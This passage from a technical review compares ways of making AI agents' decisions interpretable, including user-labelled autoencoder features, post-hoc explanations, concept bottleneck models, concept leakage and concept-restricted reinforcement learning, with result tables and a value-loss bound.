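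An autoencoder then compressed each image into four numbers. One classifier had to predict the colour from the first number alone, and another had to predict the type from the second. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, L_{\text{image}} + \beta\, L_{\text{spread}} + \gamma \sum_i H(z_i w_i,\, y_i)$$

The first part is the error in rebuilding the image, and the second keeps the distribution of the numbers close to a standard bell curve. In the third, $z_i$ is the number reserved for one group of labels, $w_i$ contains the weights of that group's classifier, $y_i$ is the user's label, and $H$ penalises wrong predictions. Unlabelled images contribute only to the first two parts. After training, the system gives a new image the label whose examples have the closest values of the relevant $z_i$, or "unknown" if the image's value falls between those of the known labels.

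Hristov and colleagues first tested this on 3,500 computer-drawn shapes, with labels for two colours and two sizes. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Blue | Red | Unknown colour | Big | Small | Unknown size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and reconstruction | 88 | 98 | 87 | 82 | 93 | 64 |
| Labels only | 76 | 78 | 29 | 84 | 87 | 52 |
| Reconstruction only | 5 | 37 | 23 | 45 | 34 | 26 |

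The researchers also checked whether images of the same colour had similar values for the colour number while their other numbers varied freely. Both versions trained with labels passed, and the version without labels failed. Its very low scores in the table exaggerate the failure, because the researchers assigned the first number to colour without checking whether another number fitted better.

When Hristov and colleagues labelled the same drawings by shape and size, the first number came to represent shape, so the representation followed the user's interests. The full system scored lower than the version trained only on labels for hearts (70 against 97), but it was much better at recognising unfamiliar types of real objects (81 against 41). They did not test whether people could use the representation.

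Two of the four numbers had no labels. The network could use them to encode things like position, which it needed to rebuild the image but the user hadn't named. A planner that used all four numbers could therefore make distinctions that nobody had named and the user couldn't interpret.

### The cost of each approach

Adding explanations afterwards doesn't change the agent's performance, but the explanation may not describe how the agent reached its decision. Sreedharan and colleagues' system describes the agent's model of the task and assumes the agent reasons correctly from that model. They acknowledge that an agent may behave differently, and that the explanation can then create undeserved trust. For example, an agent may have learned to jump at a certain spot whether or not there is a skull. "Moving left fails because of the skull" would still be true of the game, but it wouldn't be why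 the agent jumped. A developer could test this by removing the skull and checking whether the agent now walks left.

The stricter alternative is a concept bottleneck, a model that must base its decisions on a list of named concepts. The list may lack a distinction the decision needs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using drawings of fictional robots whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. An ordinary network classified 88% of the drawings correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck before and after the researchers corrected all its mistakes about concepts.

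| Concepts available | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Those that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those that annotators would list from the training robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |

The training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes, so the second list had no concept for the other four. Even after every correction, the model was correct for 77% of robots with an unlisted foot shape and 92% of the others. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a network that used a single encoding of the image for both the concepts and the final answer. This network was 8 percentage points more accurate without the training on incomplete concepts.

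Human concepts can also improve a model when they suit the task. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models had to pass uncertain boards to a person and reach about 99% accuracy on the rest. At the higher image resolution, the standard concept model handled about 80% of boards on its own, while the ordinary network handled less than 3%.

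A concept bottleneck doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. When a program had labelled the robots' concepts, correcting the standard model's concept values made its answers worse by about 15 points on average. The model had been using extra information in the exact strength of each concept value, and the corrections removed that information. Marconato and colleagues describe this as concept leakage, and a person who reads only the concept names will miss it.

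Those experiments involved classifying images. For agents that choose a series of actions, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on the loss from a short vocabulary:

$$V^{*}(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1 - \gamma)^2}$$

The left side is the reward that the best agent can expect from state $s$, minus what the best agent restricted to the concepts can expect. $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in the value of any action between two states that have the same concepts. $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the concepts separate all states where actions have different values, $\epsilon$ is zero and the restriction loses no reward. Otherwise the guarantee is weak, because with a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 the limit is 20,000 times $\epsilon$.

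The measured losses varied widely. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two concepts limited the score to 38 out of 100. With three concepts and 95% accurate classifiers, the score reached 77. In a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the score was 93 with equally accurate classifiers. Raman and colleagues' algorithm selects the concepts that best separate states with different action values, so developers could use it to find which of a user's words the agent needs most. But it can only choose from the list it receives.

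Two other studies found little or no loss. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck, trained on robot data from LIBERO, that recognised concepts such as "bowl" and "grasped" with an average accuracy of 91.9%. The images it predicted looked almost as good as before, but image quality is a weaker test than whether a robot still completes its tasks. *Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss for agents playing the board game Go. When the researchers replaced an agent's moves with random ones in the 15.4% of positions where a certain concept was active, its win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%, so those moves clearly mattered. But the concept is called C16, so the study doesn't show how much performance an agent would lose if its concepts had to be ordinary words.

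*CDE* (2025) uses a vision-language model to supply concepts as imperfect training signals, but doesn't require the agent to base its actions on them. A missing or wrong concept should therefore do less damage. But because the agent can ignore the concepts, users still have to test whether they explain its behaviour.
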